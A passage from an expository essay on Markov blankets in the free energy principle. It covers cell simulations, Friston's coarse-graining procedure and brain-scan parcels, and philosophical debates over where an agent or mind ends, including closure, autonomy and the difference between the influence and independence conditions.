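It is less clear why the internal cell ended up in the middle. Swapping the labels "internal" and "sensory" leaves the matrix unchanged, so it would fit a sensory cell surrounded by internal ones equally well. Some other setting in the simulation presumably determined the arrangement. The definition of a blanket has the same symmetry between inside and outside.

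Palacios and colleagues got the same arrangement from different random starting positions and states, but it was more sensitive to the priors. Small changes in how fast the signals faded or how readily the cells moved altered the final positions and could produce more than one internal cell.

The robustness to starting positions also has limits. Palacios and colleagues simulated only the final stage, with the cells already near the arrangement they would settle into. Cells that start too far away may never form a bounded structure. The sensors were also almost free of noise, with random errors of about 0.0003. Levin's tadpoles, by contrast, build a largely normal face even after experimenters displace its organs. Palacios and colleagues attribute this robustness to control and feedback mechanisms that real organisms have and their simulation lacks.

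### Sixteen groups of sixteen

The second simulation repeated the design at two levels, with 256 cells in 16 groups of 16. Each cell now had two sets of probabilities, one for its own role within its group and one for the group's role in the larger arrangement. The same matrix applied at both levels. Each group's signal to the others was the average of its cells' signals.

To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated individual cells in only one group and assumed that the other fifteen behaved like it on average. In effect, they simulated 16 cells and 15 averages rather than 256 cells. This leaves out any irregularities within the other groups that might have disrupted the larger arrangement.

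Internal, active and sensory units formed at both levels. In the group examined in detail, the cells had begun to take on distinct types after the first time step. Their probabilities for the group's role took much longer to settle, in some cells until the last step. The group became an active unit in the larger arrangement, and all its cells converged on that role for it, although their own roles within the group differed.

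The upper level settles more slowly, which fits Kirchhoff and colleagues' account that wholes change slowly and their parts change quickly. This is only modest support, since we would hardly expect a group to take on a stable role before its cells have.

### What the cells start with

The larger blanket depended on priors built into the cells. Every cell started with the equivalent of a belief that it belonged to a blanket, and in the second simulation also that its group belonged to a still larger one. Palacios and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the priors as "carefully crafted". By "belief" they mean only that the equations can be read as updating probabilities, much as a folding molecule behaves as if it were trying to minimise its thermodynamic free energy.

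The simulations therefore test whether local signals are enough to build a blanket when every cell has the rules for one but no plan of where to go. They don't test whether nested blankets arise among cells that regulate only themselves. Local signals are enough, and this is a real result because the rules did not specify the number of cells of each type or their layout.

Palacios and colleagues claim only a proof of principle. They write that minimising free energy leads to nested blankets given the right generative model, and that many systems which minimise free energy will not form them. The simulations support that claim but are weaker evidence about real tissues, because their results depended mostly on the priors, which nobody measured in a cell. Palacios and colleagues assume that natural selection supplies such priors, but they do not simulate selection.

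The lack of an environment is a more serious problem for using blankets to measure extent. The simulation contains only 16 cells, so each cell's surroundings consist entirely of other cells. Palacios and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that self-organisation does not require an outside environment. But a blanket is supposed to separate an inside from an outside, and here the sensory cells have nothing outside the group to sense. The simulation shows that internal cells can be kept apart from sensory ones, but because the group has nothing to control, it can't show whether a group with a larger blanket also has a larger reach of control.

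Even the separation between the layers is approximate. An exponentially fading signal never reaches zero, so 14 per cent of the signal from a sensory cell two units away still reaches the centre directly.

Palacios and colleagues speculate that nested structures are common in living things because such structures reduce free energy over evolutionary time. They suggest a more informative experiment, which is to block the larger blanket from forming and compare the free energy with and without it. This would at least show whether the cells in the simulation gain anything from the upper level.

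### Grouping and reduction

Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, instead builds larger blankets by summarising smaller ones. He defines a state as a summary of the blanket of some smaller thing. That thing has states of its own, which summarise still smaller blankets, and so on without end. For example, an astronomer can describe the Earth by its position, velocity and irradiation. Closer up, one finds weather and cities, then commuters, then the neurons in a commuter's brain.

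The practical part of the theory is a procedure with two operations.

The first step is grouping. One lists which states directly influence which, picks out a densely connected set as internal, and finds its blanket by Pearl's rule. Friston calls the internal states and their blanket together a particle. One repeats the process with the remaining states until every state belongs to a particle. Towards the end, the leftover states usually all belong to the blankets of earlier particles, so the last few particles may have no internal states.

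The second operation is reduction. It discards each particle's internal states, because they do not directly affect other particles. It then replaces the blanket states with a few weighted combinations of them, dropping combinations that die away quickly. The remaining, slowly changing combinations become the states at the next scale, and grouping starts again. Replacing many detailed variables with fewer summary variables is called coarse-graining. Friston takes the idea of repeating it from renormalisation group theory in physics.

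Lengthening the chain of four beads to six shows what reduction does. Treat the six beads as three neighbouring pairs. If a pair is disturbed while its neighbours stay still, the average position of its two beads returns to rest at a rate of 1 (in suitable units), and the difference between them disappears at a rate of 3. Reduction keeps the slow average and drops the fast difference. The result is a chain of three units in which only neighbours interact, which has the same form as the original chain. (Friston's procedure would also discard the two end beads as internal, but keeping them makes the arithmetic easier.)

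The reduced chain is a good approximation, giving a correlation of 0.33 between the first and third pairs when the true figure is 0.35. But it makes the middle pair an exact blanket between the other two, whereas in the full chain, fixing the average of the middle pair leaves a correlation of about −0.10 between the averages of the outer pairs. This happens because, for any given average, bead 3 can be further to the right only if bead 4 is further to the left, and each pulls its own neighbour along. Fixing both middle beads separately would remove the correlation. Coarse-graining can therefore turn an exact blanket into an approximate one, and the change can't be detected from the reduced model, which has dropped the variable responsible.

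The beads also show how little the procedure requires. They have no goals and do not maintain themselves, but one can still group them into larger units that have blankets. Kirchhoff and colleagues' requirement that the whole should help to sustain itself is much more demanding, and the grouping step does not check for it.

The procedure does not give a unique answer either. Friston notes that any system can be partitioned into particles in many ways, and in his examples the user chooses how many internal states to look for at each level. In a simulated soup similar to the one from 2013, he again sets the number of internal molecules at eight. This time he also gives each molecule its own blanket, made up of all but one of its states, so the blanket around the cluster consists of smaller blankets.

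### From 1,024 patches of brain to one

In *Parcels and particles*, Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021) applied the procedure to functional magnetic resonance imaging data from one person's brain. This imaging tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The person watched moving and stationary dots during 360 scans, which took about 19 minutes in total.

The study divided the brain into 1,024 small patches, summarised each by a single number, and estimated how strongly each patch influenced the others. It ruled out links longer than 32 millimetres in advance, except those between matching places in the two hemispheres. It also deleted nearly 60 per cent of the estimated links because they didn't improve the model's accuracy enough to justify the added complexity. It then repeated the grouping and reduction steps until one particle remained.

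| Scale | Particles | Summary states | Typical time for a disturbance to fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | about 1 second |
| 2 | 57 | 296 | up to about 10 seconds |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 5 to 10 seconds |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | about 10 seconds |

The 57 particles were roughly the size of the areas that anatomists distinguish by their cell structure, and the five were closer in size to whole lobes. One particle at the second scale covered the primary visual cortex and neighbouring areas. It had one internal state, 29 active states and 44 sensory states, and the researchers compared its layout to a fried egg, with the internal state as the yolk.

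On average, each step up made the particles 2.13 times wider and their dynamics 2.37 times slower. Friston and colleagues extrapolated this trend far beyond the brain, to a time scale of 3.2 hours at a width of 15.5 metres, which they match to a dinner party for six. They also extrapolate to a scientific conference but warn readers not to take that example too seriously, and the same caution seems to apply to the dinner party.

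The procedure guarantees the slowing, because reduction keeps only the slow combinations at each step. The slowing is therefore not evidence that larger wholes change more slowly than their parts. The scan could have given a figure other than 2.37, but the general trend would have been the same.

The number of particles also depends on the settings. Friston and colleagues gave each particle at the second scale a single internal state for simplicity, so 57 is not the number of natural parts in the brain. They originally wanted a practical method for dividing up brain scans, but the theory, including whether the partition is unique, proved too involved, so they present the work as a case study.

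The final particle is a poor guide to the extent of a person. The series ends with a whole brain because the data came from one brain and the procedure grouped all the data, not because it identified a boundary between the person and the world. The final particle also has eight internal states, 24 sensory states and no active states, although the person could obviously act. "Sensory" and "active" here describe the direction of influences in a reduced model and need not correspond to senses and muscles.

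### When several agents count as one

de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, approaches the problem as an engineer. He wants to build large robotic systems out of smaller agents, each of which minimises free energy, and asks when the whole system can be described as an agent of the same kind.

His construction first divides each agent's sensory and active states into outward-facing ones, which deal with the world beyond the group, and inward-facing ones, which deal with other members. All members' outward-facing states together form the group's blanket. The group's internal states include the inward-facing states, each member's own internal states, the signals between members, and the parts of the environment that carry those signals.

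The group counts as a single agent if it meets three conditions:

1. Members influence one another only through their blankets and the environment they share, and never directly from one agent's internal states to another's.
2. Each member's own inference runs faster than the exchanges between members, so that one can average over it.
3. The group and its surroundings together have a steady state.

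Palacios and colleagues instead treat a whole cell as a sensory, active or internal unit. In de Vries's design, the group's blanket consists of its members' outward-facing states, and all their other states are internal to the group. By his definition, the 16 cells of the first simulation would have no collective blanket, because everything they sense and release concerns other cells in the group.

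None of the three conditions concerns the size of the group's goals. A group could meet them all without pursuing anything more ambitious than its members do separately, so the conditions do not establish the link between a larger blanket and a larger cognitive light cone that Pezzulo and Levin need.

de Vries illustrates the conditions with three football-playing robots. The first and third robots communicate only through the second. Their cameras and kicks face outwards, towards the ball and the opponents, and become the senses and actions of the team. Gestures between teammates, their relative positions and the passing lanes between them become the team's internal states. He describes this as a schematic application of the conditions rather than a formal derivation, and adds that the engineering case for the approach remains largely unvalidated.

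The example shows how hard the conditions are to meet. An opponent who steps into a passing lane changes one of the team's internal states directly, bypassing the robots' cameras, which a Markov blanket doesn't allow. A gesture that opponents can see is also a problem, because an internal state then directly affects external ones. Private radio messages would fit the conditions better. One could also reclassify the passing lanes as external, but the robots would then be coordinating partly through the world outside the team. The steady-state condition is also hard to meet, because a match ends and its score never goes down. The team can have a steady state only in a description that leaves out the clock and the score.

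## Which of many blankets bounds the agent

Even a simple chain of beads has many blankets. In the four-bead chain, six runs of one or more neighbouring beads have a blanket with at least one bead beyond it. In a 100-bead chain, 5,046 runs do. Of these runs, 98 start at bead 1 and fit one inside another. Lengthening the chain therefore adds levels of nesting, but it doesn't make the chain any more like an agent.

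The runs can also overlap. In a chain of six beads, beads 2 and 3 have the blanket {1, 4}, while beads 3 and 4 have the blanket {2, 5}. Neither pair contains the other, and bead 4 is part of the first system's boundary but inside the second system. So the definition doesn't guarantee a nested hierarchy like that of cells, organs and bodies.

A rock is much the same. Suppose a round rock with a radius of 10 centimetres consists of 100 concentric shells, and heat passes only between neighbouring shells. Any two adjacent shells, excluding the innermost, can serve as a blanket. The outer shell of the pair responds to what surrounds it but not directly to the core, while the inner shell responds to the core but not directly to the surroundings. They therefore fit Friston's definitions of sensory and active states, respectively. Judged by the pattern of influences alone, the rock has 98 nested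 blankets, each with its own sensory and active states.

Kirchhoff and colleagues discuss two pendulums hanging from a movable beam, which they treat as the blanket. Each pendulum's swing nudges the beam, which nudges the other pendulum, and the two fall into step, as Christiaan Huygens noticed with clocks in the seventeenth century. Once they have synchronised, the motion of one is a good guide to the motion of the other, so each counts as a model of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference", where active inference is the free energy principle's term for perceiving and acting in ways that keep free energy low. They don't regard the pendulums as autonomous. The arrangement is also symmetrical, so nothing in it makes one pendulum the agent and the other its environment.

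Measuring an agent by its blanket therefore requires a reason to prefer one blanket to the others. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in the case of the mind, disagreeing over whether it ends at the brain, at the skin or somewhere beyond.

### The edge of the nervous system

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy puts the boundary at the edge of the nervous system. He starts from the theory that the brain works by minimising prediction error, the mismatch between the sensory signals it expects and those it gets. *The self-evidencing brain* (2016) argues that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord. It ends there because, on this theory, the brain moves an arm by predicting how the arm will feel once it has moved, and spinal reflexes then make the prediction come true. For Hohwy, muscles, bones and everything beyond the skin are outside the mind, and the brain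 has to infer what they are doing.

Hohwy (2017), in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, draws a sceptical conclusion from this. If a demon sent the brain exactly the signals that a real arm would send, the brain could not tell the difference. That seems right, but being cut off from the outside can't single out the brain, because something similar is true at every other blanket. A liver cell has no access to the rest of the body except through its membrane, and bead 1 carries no information about bead 4 beyond what bead 2 already carries.

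Hohwy accepts that blankets are multiple and nested, and that the choice among them is partly pragmatic. He still thinks the brain's blanket has a special status, and he proposes ranking the candidate systems by how well they revisit "a limited (but not too small) set of states" over the long run. A system that does this well has low entropy, meaning it spends most of its time in a few of its possible states. Hohwy finds it most plausible that the nervous system ranks highest, because combinations of a person and a tool do not last.

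He needs the words in brackets because adding parts to a system can never lower its total entropy. A switch that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. Adding a second, independent switch of the same kind raises the total to 2 bits, while adding one that always copies the first leaves it at 1 bit. Ranking by low entropy alone would therefore favour a single neuron over the brain that contains it and, at a coarse level of description, an unchanging rock over either.

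Requiring the set of states to be "not too small" excludes these cases, but without a threshold, we must already know roughly which system should count as the agent to apply the requirement. Hohwy's wording suggests this, since he describes that system as the nervous system of "what we normally identify as a biological organism".

He calls a system of this kind self-evidencing, meaning that it explains its observations, which are in turn evidence for it. For example, a galaxy's motion away from us explains the redshift of its light, and the redshift is our evidence that the galaxy is moving away. The idea does not by itself favour the brain, and Hohwy applies it to biological agents such as humans in *The Self-Evidencing Agent*.

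### A boundary that moves

Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that the blankets of living things are neither unique nor stationary. His main example is the caterpillar that becomes a butterfly, which moves and feeds differently. During the change, as Kirchhoff and colleagues describe, most of the caterpillar's body breaks down into a mass of undifferentiated cells. Clark points out that the animal survives by changing this way, though the change would count as a failure to survive if an agent had to keep returning to the same states behind the same blanket. One conjecture is that metamorphosis lets young and adults share a territory without competing for food. Clark concludes that the agent is the whole life cycle, a process that produces a succession of differently organised blankets.

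This seems right about insects, but it reduces the role of blankets in identifying an agent. By Clark's own account, no stable blanket lasts through the life cycle, so something else must make the caterpillar and the butterfly one agent. He appeals to a continuous process under genetic control, and notes that blocking the relevant genes can stop a caterpillar from becoming a pupa.

When a parasitic wasp lays an egg in a caterpillar, one bounded creature also gives way to another without any gap, but nobody thinks the caterpillar has turned into a wasp. We tell the two cases apart by lineage and development, and the sequence of blankets alone would not be enough to do so.

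Clark thinks people are "mentally metamorphic" because they absorb new tools into their thinking throughout their lives. In 1998 he and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes addresses in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook holds some of Otto's beliefs and so forms part of his mind. Hohwy objects that it is far from clear how a notebook could help minimise prediction error.

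Clark answers that a part need not do what the whole does. Some birds swallow stones to grind their food, and these inert stones help keep the birds alive. He also imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed snapshots and later interpret them like fresh input from the eyes. He argues that we would count the snapshots as part of an alien's mind, so excluding the notebook because it is outside the skin would be prejudice.

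Hohwy also objects that the notebook would lie outside one boundary, because Otto has to look at it, and inside another, because it is supposedly part of his mind. There would then be two overlapping agents in one body. Clark compares the notebook to spectacles, which help determine what evidence the wearer receives but become just another object in the world when lost. The comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because spectacles play these roles at different times and the notebook plays both at once. But overlap is normal for blankets, as the chain of six beads shows, so Hohwy's objection is better evidence against the assumption that every blanket belongs to an agent than against the notebook being part of Otto's mind.

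### Webs and air bubbles

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, in *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, share Hohwy's premise that an agent must keep prediction error low on average and over the long run. They conclude that the relevant blanket surrounds the whole body, because prediction error depends on what kind of body the agent has and where it lives. Sometimes the blanket extends beyond the body. A spider's web adds to the surface with which the spider senses its prey, and the spider repairs the web, so Kirchhoff and Kiverstein draw the boundary around both. They include Otto's notebook on similar grounds, because without it he would keep finding that the world did not match his expectations.

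Kirchhoff and colleagues had already made a similar claim about the water boatman, an insect that breathes underwater by trapping air bubbles with tiny hairs on its abdomen. As the insect uses up the oxygen in a bubble, more enters from the surrounding water, so the supply could last indefinitely. They argue that the bubbles are part of the insect's blanket, because without them it could not minimise its free energy.

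If being necessary for staying underwater were enough to make the air bubbles part of the insect's blanket, the pond would be part of it too, because the insect also needs the oxygen dissolved in the water. The example is also unclear about where the blanket lies. Kirchhoff and colleagues introduce it as a case in which part of the environment belongs to an animal's internal states, but then assign the bubbles to the blanket. If the air is internal, the blanket lies where the air meets the water, whereas if the air is the blanket, the inside ends at the insect's body. These boundaries are only a few millimetres apart, but the example was meant to show where the boundary goes.

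### One rule and two answers

Hohwy places the boundary inside the skin, while Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, starting from the same rule, sometimes place it outside. In *Extended predictive minds*, Marco Facchin takes this disagreement as a sign that the rule does not make minds any easier to locate. He is not defending Hohwy, since he believes that minds sometimes do extend into the world.

Facchin also argues that the rule gives wrong answers. People keep their bodies at about 36.6 °C partly by sweating, shivering and wearing clothes. Clothes therefore help to keep surprise low on average and over the long run, but they don't process information and are plainly not part of anyone's thinking. A reviewer objected that people change their clothes, so no particular garment keeps surprise low for long. Facchin replies by imagining a society in which everyone wears one indestructible outfit for life.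 Besides, most people keep the same liver for life, and it helps to regulate temperature without doing any thinking.

Including the liver is a problem only if the rule is meant to show where the mind ends. The liver is part of the animal, so the rule could still be right about the agent's extent. Clark similarly warns against assuming that metabolism and thought have the same boundaries. Clothes are a harder case, whether the rule is about the mind or the agent. If they count because they help keep a person warm, it is difficult to exclude the house, the boiler and the gas supply.

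Facchin also gives an example of something the rule wrongly leaves out. A surgeon removes part of a child's brain after an accident, and the child recovers and lives a long life. Before the operation, the tissue was surely part of what the child thought with, even though it contributed nothing for most of the person's life. The same problem arises for bodies, since milk teeth belong to a child's body even though they soon fall out.

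One could reply that the rule ranks whole systems, and that a part belongs to whichever system it is in at the time. This reply fits Hohwy's wording fairly well and handles the cases of the brain tissue and the milk teeth. But it leaves no independent way to decide whether Otto's notebook is in the system, which was the point in dispute.

### Whether many blankets mean many selves

*Multiscale integration* gives up the search for a single boundary and argues that the relevant boundary depends on what researchers want to explain. In its examples, mental arithmetic relies mainly on states inside a person, walking mainly on the body, and driving a car mainly on the environment and shared practices. The paper nevertheless holds that blankets are real, because a system's own dynamics create them.

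A system can have many Markov blankets at once, even if the researcher's question determines which one is relevant. Similarly, a country can have counties, river basins and dialect regions, and a geographer's question determines which of them to map. But Pezzulo and Levin wanted the blanket to measure the scale of the self. If the relevant blanket changes with the question, a person has one scale for a neurologist and another for an ecologist, so there is no single extent to measure.

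Facchin makes a related objection about the mind. A neuroscientist may be interested only in the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, but this doesn't show that the mind is the hippocampus. A researcher's interests can't settle where a mind ends, because that is a question about the world. And if some further criterion selects the right blanket, that criterion, rather than the blanket, settles where the mind ends.

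Nested blankets add very little to the evidence that organisms are made of selves within selves, although a defender could call the plurality of blankets a discovery of those selves. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it would be less likely were the hypothesis false, and nested blankets occur almost anywhere that influences are mostly local. If a rock with 98 nested blankets is not a society of selves, then finding a handful in an animal is little reason to think the animal is one. There is independent evidence for some of these levels. For example, cells can live and divide in a dish, and surgeons can move a kidney from one body to another.

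Clark also doubts that blankets can settle where a mind ends. He discusses an experiment that timed people reading emotional sentences. Those with faces stiffened by Botox took longer, which suggests that moving the face plays some part in understanding the sentences. This raises the question of whether the facial movement is part of the thinking or only an input to it. One can rephrase the question as whether the movement lies inside or outside the mind's blanket, but Clark writes that this translation "goes no way at all towards providing an answer".

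Facchin traces the difficulty to the definition. A blanket is always the blanket of a chosen variable or set of variables, so a graph alone doesn't determine one. In his 2013 simulation, for example, Friston chose the internal particles before finding their blanket. Using a blanket to discover which system we are dealing with would therefore be circular. Later automatic grouping procedures avoid this to some extent, but Facchin notes that they still produce many nested blankets, so the problem of choosing among them remains.

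Even when a variable is well chosen, its blanket may not be the kind of thing that could bound an agent. Facchin imagines a statistical model of a person that includes factors associated with depression, such as divorce, unemployment and humiliation. These factors could form the blanket of the variables that describe the person's thinking, but it would make little sense to say that being divorced is part of the boundary between someone's mind and the world.

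Using the blanket to define "internal" does not help either. If Otto's notebook is part of his mind and a blanket bounds the mind, then the notebook is internal by definition. Clark, who has long argued that minds extend outside the head, becomes an internalist, a consequence Hohwy noticed of his own definition. Everyone can then agree that the mind is internal and still disagree about whether the notebook is part of it.

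Facchin (2022), in *There is no "inference within a model"*, reaches the same verdict whether one takes blankets as statistical tools or as physical boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues also hold that drawing metaphysical conclusions from blankets requires additional philosophical premises. Two conditions in the literature could serve as these premises, and each would at least distinguish an organism from a rock.

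### Planning ahead

Kirchhoff and colleagues try to exclude the pendulums by distinguishing mere active inference from adaptive active inference. An adaptive system's generative model includes the future consequences of its actions. The system compares its possible actions and takes the one with the lowest expected free energy.

They illustrate this with an animal that cannot swim and is near a river. To use made-up numbers, suppose the animal's model gives a probability of 99 per cent to being on land and 1 per cent to being in the water. Being on land then has a surprise of 0.01, and being in the water has a surprise of 4.61. If walking along the bank carries a 10 per cent risk of falling in, the expected surprise is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 0.47. Keeping well back cuts the risk to 1 per cent and the expected surprise to 0.06, so the animal keeps back.

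The full calculation also favours actions that reduce uncertainty. An animal with no expectations about water might therefore jump in to find out what happens. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that its species would soon evolve such expectations through natural selection.

A pendulum makes no such comparison, so the distinction does separate the two cases. Kirchhoff and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the pendulums are "enslaved" by the here and now because they form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. But in Friston's equations of motion, the change in every state depends only on present states, for a cell as much as for a pendulum. An animal that remembers last year's flood differs from a pendulum in what its present state contains, which includes the memory stored in its brain.

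Planning distinguishes the animal from the pendulum. Both have blankets, and a blanket alone does not show whether the system behind it compares possible futures. Kirchhoff and colleagues connect planning to blankets by saying that models with enough depth consist of nested, many-layered blankets. That may be true of brains, but the layers of a rock have no such depth, so nesting alone does not produce it.

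Planning also shows that an agent is present, but not where it ends. When a walker plans a route with a map, the planning takes place within a part of the walker's brain, within the walker, and within the larger system of walker and map. One could choose the smallest system that plans, which excludes the map, or the largest that contributes to the plan, which includes it. Either choice would require an additional rule.

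Planning gives awkward results even as a test for agents. A heating controller that compares several schedules against a weather forecast seems to pass or nearly pass. Bacteria may fail if, as Clark suggests of some simple organisms, they survive by fixed, inherited responses to what they detect, without predicting anything. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue instead that any living thing that regulates itself must have a model that extends into the future. If Clark is right, the test excludes some of the single cells that Levin's account of the self starts from.

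The sea squirt is also a problem for the view that planning is what makes something an agent. The young animal swims until it finds a place to settle, and then digests its own brain. Kirchhoff and colleagues present this as the ideal outcome of adaptive inference, a life so predictable that the animal has become rather like a pendulum. But the adult still feeds and maintains its body, and on the planning view it apparently stops being an agent by reaching that ideal outcome.

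### Producing one's own parts

The sea squirt still differs from a pendulum because it makes the material it consists of. Theorists of life call this organisational or operational closure. A network of processes is closed in this sense if each process depends on at least one other in the network and supports at least one other. *Multiscale integration* gives the example of four chemical reactions, each of which runs fast enough only because of molecules that the four reactions produce.

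A closed network can still depend on or affect things outside it. A plant depends on sunlight, but the sun is outside the plant's network because it does not depend on the plant. A footprint is also outside the network of the animal that made it, because it normally does nothing to keep the animal going.

Both *Multiscale integration* and Kirchhoff and colleagues say that a Markov blanket expresses closure in statistical terms. However, a system can easily have one without the other. For example, a plastic capsule could contain some of the same chemicals as a cell and have pores that let the same nutrients through. Over a few minutes, its wall may screen the inside from the outside as well as the cell's membrane does. But the cell makes and repairs its membrane, whereas a factory made the capsule. A description of which variables screen off which others does not include this difference.

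López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, build a theory of agency around this difference and treat blankets as "derived modeling tools". They observe that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have probabilistic steady-state descriptions, which can be useful but do not identify which of these systems produce their own boundaries. For this point they cite the philosopher Kathryn Nave, whose book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) finds the free energy principle inadequate. A Brain Inspired podcast interview about the book, *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, starts from individuals who are trying to survive and whose ways of doing so come to depend on, and conflict with, those of others.

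Whether a candle flame has a blanket may depend on the level of description. Friston denied that it has one, because its molecular interactions form no lasting pattern. At a coarser scale, though, a flame has hot and cool zones that can keep their shape for hours.

A flame satisfies the simple definition of closure given above, whether or not it has a blanket. Its heat melts the wax, the melted wax rises and turns to vapour, the vapour burns, and the burning produces the heat. The definition is therefore too weak to single out living things.

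López-Díaz and Gershenson require a stronger property, which they call autonomy. An autonomous system must regenerate its constraints, which are the structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that channel its processes and make them possible. A cell replaces its enzymes as they wear out, whereas a flame burns the wick it depends on and cannot grow a new one.

Time matters in this account because constraints act, decay and recover at different speeds. An enzyme may speed up a reaction within a fraction of a second and last for hours or days before the cell has to replace it. A snapshot of the cell, or a recording of a few seconds, would show the enzyme at work but not that the cell had made it. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore want evidence from experiments that interfere with a system and follow what it rebuilds.

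They think autonomy is not enough for agency. An agent must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures, so their account includes something close to the planning condition. They do not treat these properties as successive levels, and a system may have one without another. The results for six systems are roughly as follows.

| System | Has a blanket | Compares possible futures | Regenerates its own constraints |
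|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | yes | no | no |
| Coupled pendulum | yes | no | no |
| Candle flame | disputed | no | no |
| Heating controller with a forecast | yes | yes | no |
| Bacterium | yes | disputed | yes |
| Human being | yes | yes | yes |

The column for blankets hardly varies, so it can't explain why we treat these systems so differently.

Closure is also more helpful than planning in deciding where a system ends. It gives a better argument for including the water boatman's bubble than Kirchhoff and colleagues offer. The insect's hairs hold the bubble in place, and its breathing lowers the oxygen level inside, which draws in more oxygen from the water and keeps the insect alive. The insect and the bubble depend on each other, so the bubble belongs to the network. The pond is outside the network because the insect does very little to maintain it. A spider and its web pass the same test,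 since the spider spins the web from material it gets from the prey the web catches.

The test can still draw the boundary too widely. A farmer ploughs a field and the field feeds the farmer, but few people would call the field part of the farmer. One might exclude it because the farmer could buy food elsewhere, whereas a cell can't get its membrane from elsewhere. Closure then becomes a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide how strong the dependence must be.

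Closure does not single out one level either, because each cell in a body rebuilds its own membrane and the body as a whole replaces its cells. Still, multiple levels of closure are better evidence of selves within selves than multiple blankets are, because the layers of a rock and the runs of beads in a chain also have blankets but do not rebuild anything.

A blanket can still help identify what passes between a system and its surroundings, but only after someone has decided what the system is on other grounds, such as closure. If the bubble is part of the water boatman, the blanket includes the surface where air meets water, and a biologist would measure oxygen there to find out what reaches the insect. If it isn't, the biologist would measure at the insect's own breathing openings instead.

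## When a physical system has a blanket

Even a rock has blankets if they are defined by which parts directly influence which. Pearl, however, defined a blanket by conditional independence, and the two properties are easy to confuse. Millidge and colleagues require internal and external states to be conditionally independent given the blanket, and in the next sentence conclude that all influence from the environment must pass through the blanket.

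A system meets the influence condition if it has none of the direct influences that Friston's four-way division forbids, such as an external state acting on an internal one. It meets the independence condition if, under its steady-state density, internal and external states are independent given the blanket. A system can meet either condition without meeting the other.

### Two houses and the weather

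Two unheated houses with thick walls stand at opposite ends of a town. Both slowly warm or cool towards the temperature of the air outside. Suppose the air is now at 10 degrees. If one house is at 20 degrees, we can infer that the weather was warm until recently, so the other house is probably warm too. The air is the only link between the houses, but knowing its present temperature doesn't make the two indoor temperatures independent, because both houses hold heat from earlier weather.

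Let b be the air temperature and x and y the house temperatures, all measured as differences from their long-run averages. In suitable units, each line could have separate random noise of equal strength, and the temperatures could change as follows.

```
rate of change of b  =  -b      + noise
rate of change of x  =  -x + b  + noise
rate of change of y  =  -y + b  + noise
```

At steady state, b has a variance of 1, x and y each have a variance of 1.5, and every pair has a covariance of 0.5. With b fixed, the covariance between x and y is 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5)/1 = 0.25, and the variance of each is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. Their remaining correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 rather than zero, so the houses fail the independence condition even though they meet the influence condition.

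For the reverse case, suppose that x also acts directly on y with strength c. With b fixed, the covariance between x and y becomes 0.25 + 0.75c, which is zero when c is −1/3. House x now directly cools house y, yet someone who knows the air temperature learns nothing about y from x, because the direct effect exactly cancels the correlation left by their shared past. This cancellation requires an exact value of c, whereas the original failure requires only a blanket that changes and two sides that respond slowly.

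The chain of beads avoided the problem because springs pull both ways equally. In a linear system with symmetrical influences and equal noise, the precision matrix has zeros exactly where direct influences are missing. If the air and the houses affected each other with a strength of 0.5, the remaining correlation would be zero. If only the air affected the houses, with the same strength, it would be 0.06.

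A system like the beads is at equilibrium, which means that a film of it would look the same run backwards. The houses are out of equilibrium, because the air warms before they do and a backwards film would reverse that order. Organisms are also out of equilibrium, since they take in food and give off heat and waste, so the convenient equilibrium case does not apply to them.

### The gap in the 2013 argument

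In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found that the literature used "Markov blanket" for both conditions. They proved that neither condition implies the other, using counterexamples that are linear systems of the same general kind as the houses. Friston's 2013 paper relied on the influence condition, while later papers used the independence condition.

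The link between the conditions depends on how the system moves at its steady state. One part of its average motion heads towards more probable states and counteracts the noise. Another part, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states, as water swirls around a basin without changing its level. In the example, the air and each house circulate this way because the air changes and the house follows.

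For a linear system, J = (Q − Γ)H, where J contains the direct influences, H is the precision matrix, Γ contains the strengths of the noise, and Q describes the circulation. Without circulation, a zero in J means a zero in H, but with circulation, two terms can cancel to give a zero in J even when the matching entry in H is not zero. For the houses, the influence of y on x is 0.5 × (−1/3) − (−1/6) = 0, where 0.5 is the circulation between x and b, −1/3 is the precision entry for b and y, and −1/6 is the precision entry for x and y. A blanket would require the entry for x and y to be zero.

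In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) accepted that neither condition implies the other, but replied that the principle applies only to systems that meet both. They looked for a form of motion that would guarantee this, and settled on one with no circulation between the internal and active states on one side and the sensory and external states on the other. For a linear system, the influence condition then implies independence. Circulation within each group can continue, as in the brain rhythms that drive breathing. The houses fail this test because if the air is a sensory state, there is circulation between it and the internal house, and if it is an active state, there is circulation between it and the external one.

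A stricter version also forbids circulation between the blanket and the states on either side of it. Biehl and colleagues showed that the four kinds of state then form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal, in which only neighbours interact. Sensory states can no longer act directly on internal ones, so it is doubtful that they should be called sensory. Friston and colleagues answer that such chains may be common where forces are short-range, as in a cell whose sensory surface lies over its active filaments. But a receptor could then alter the cell's chemistry only through the filaments, whereas receptors are usually thought to alter it directly.

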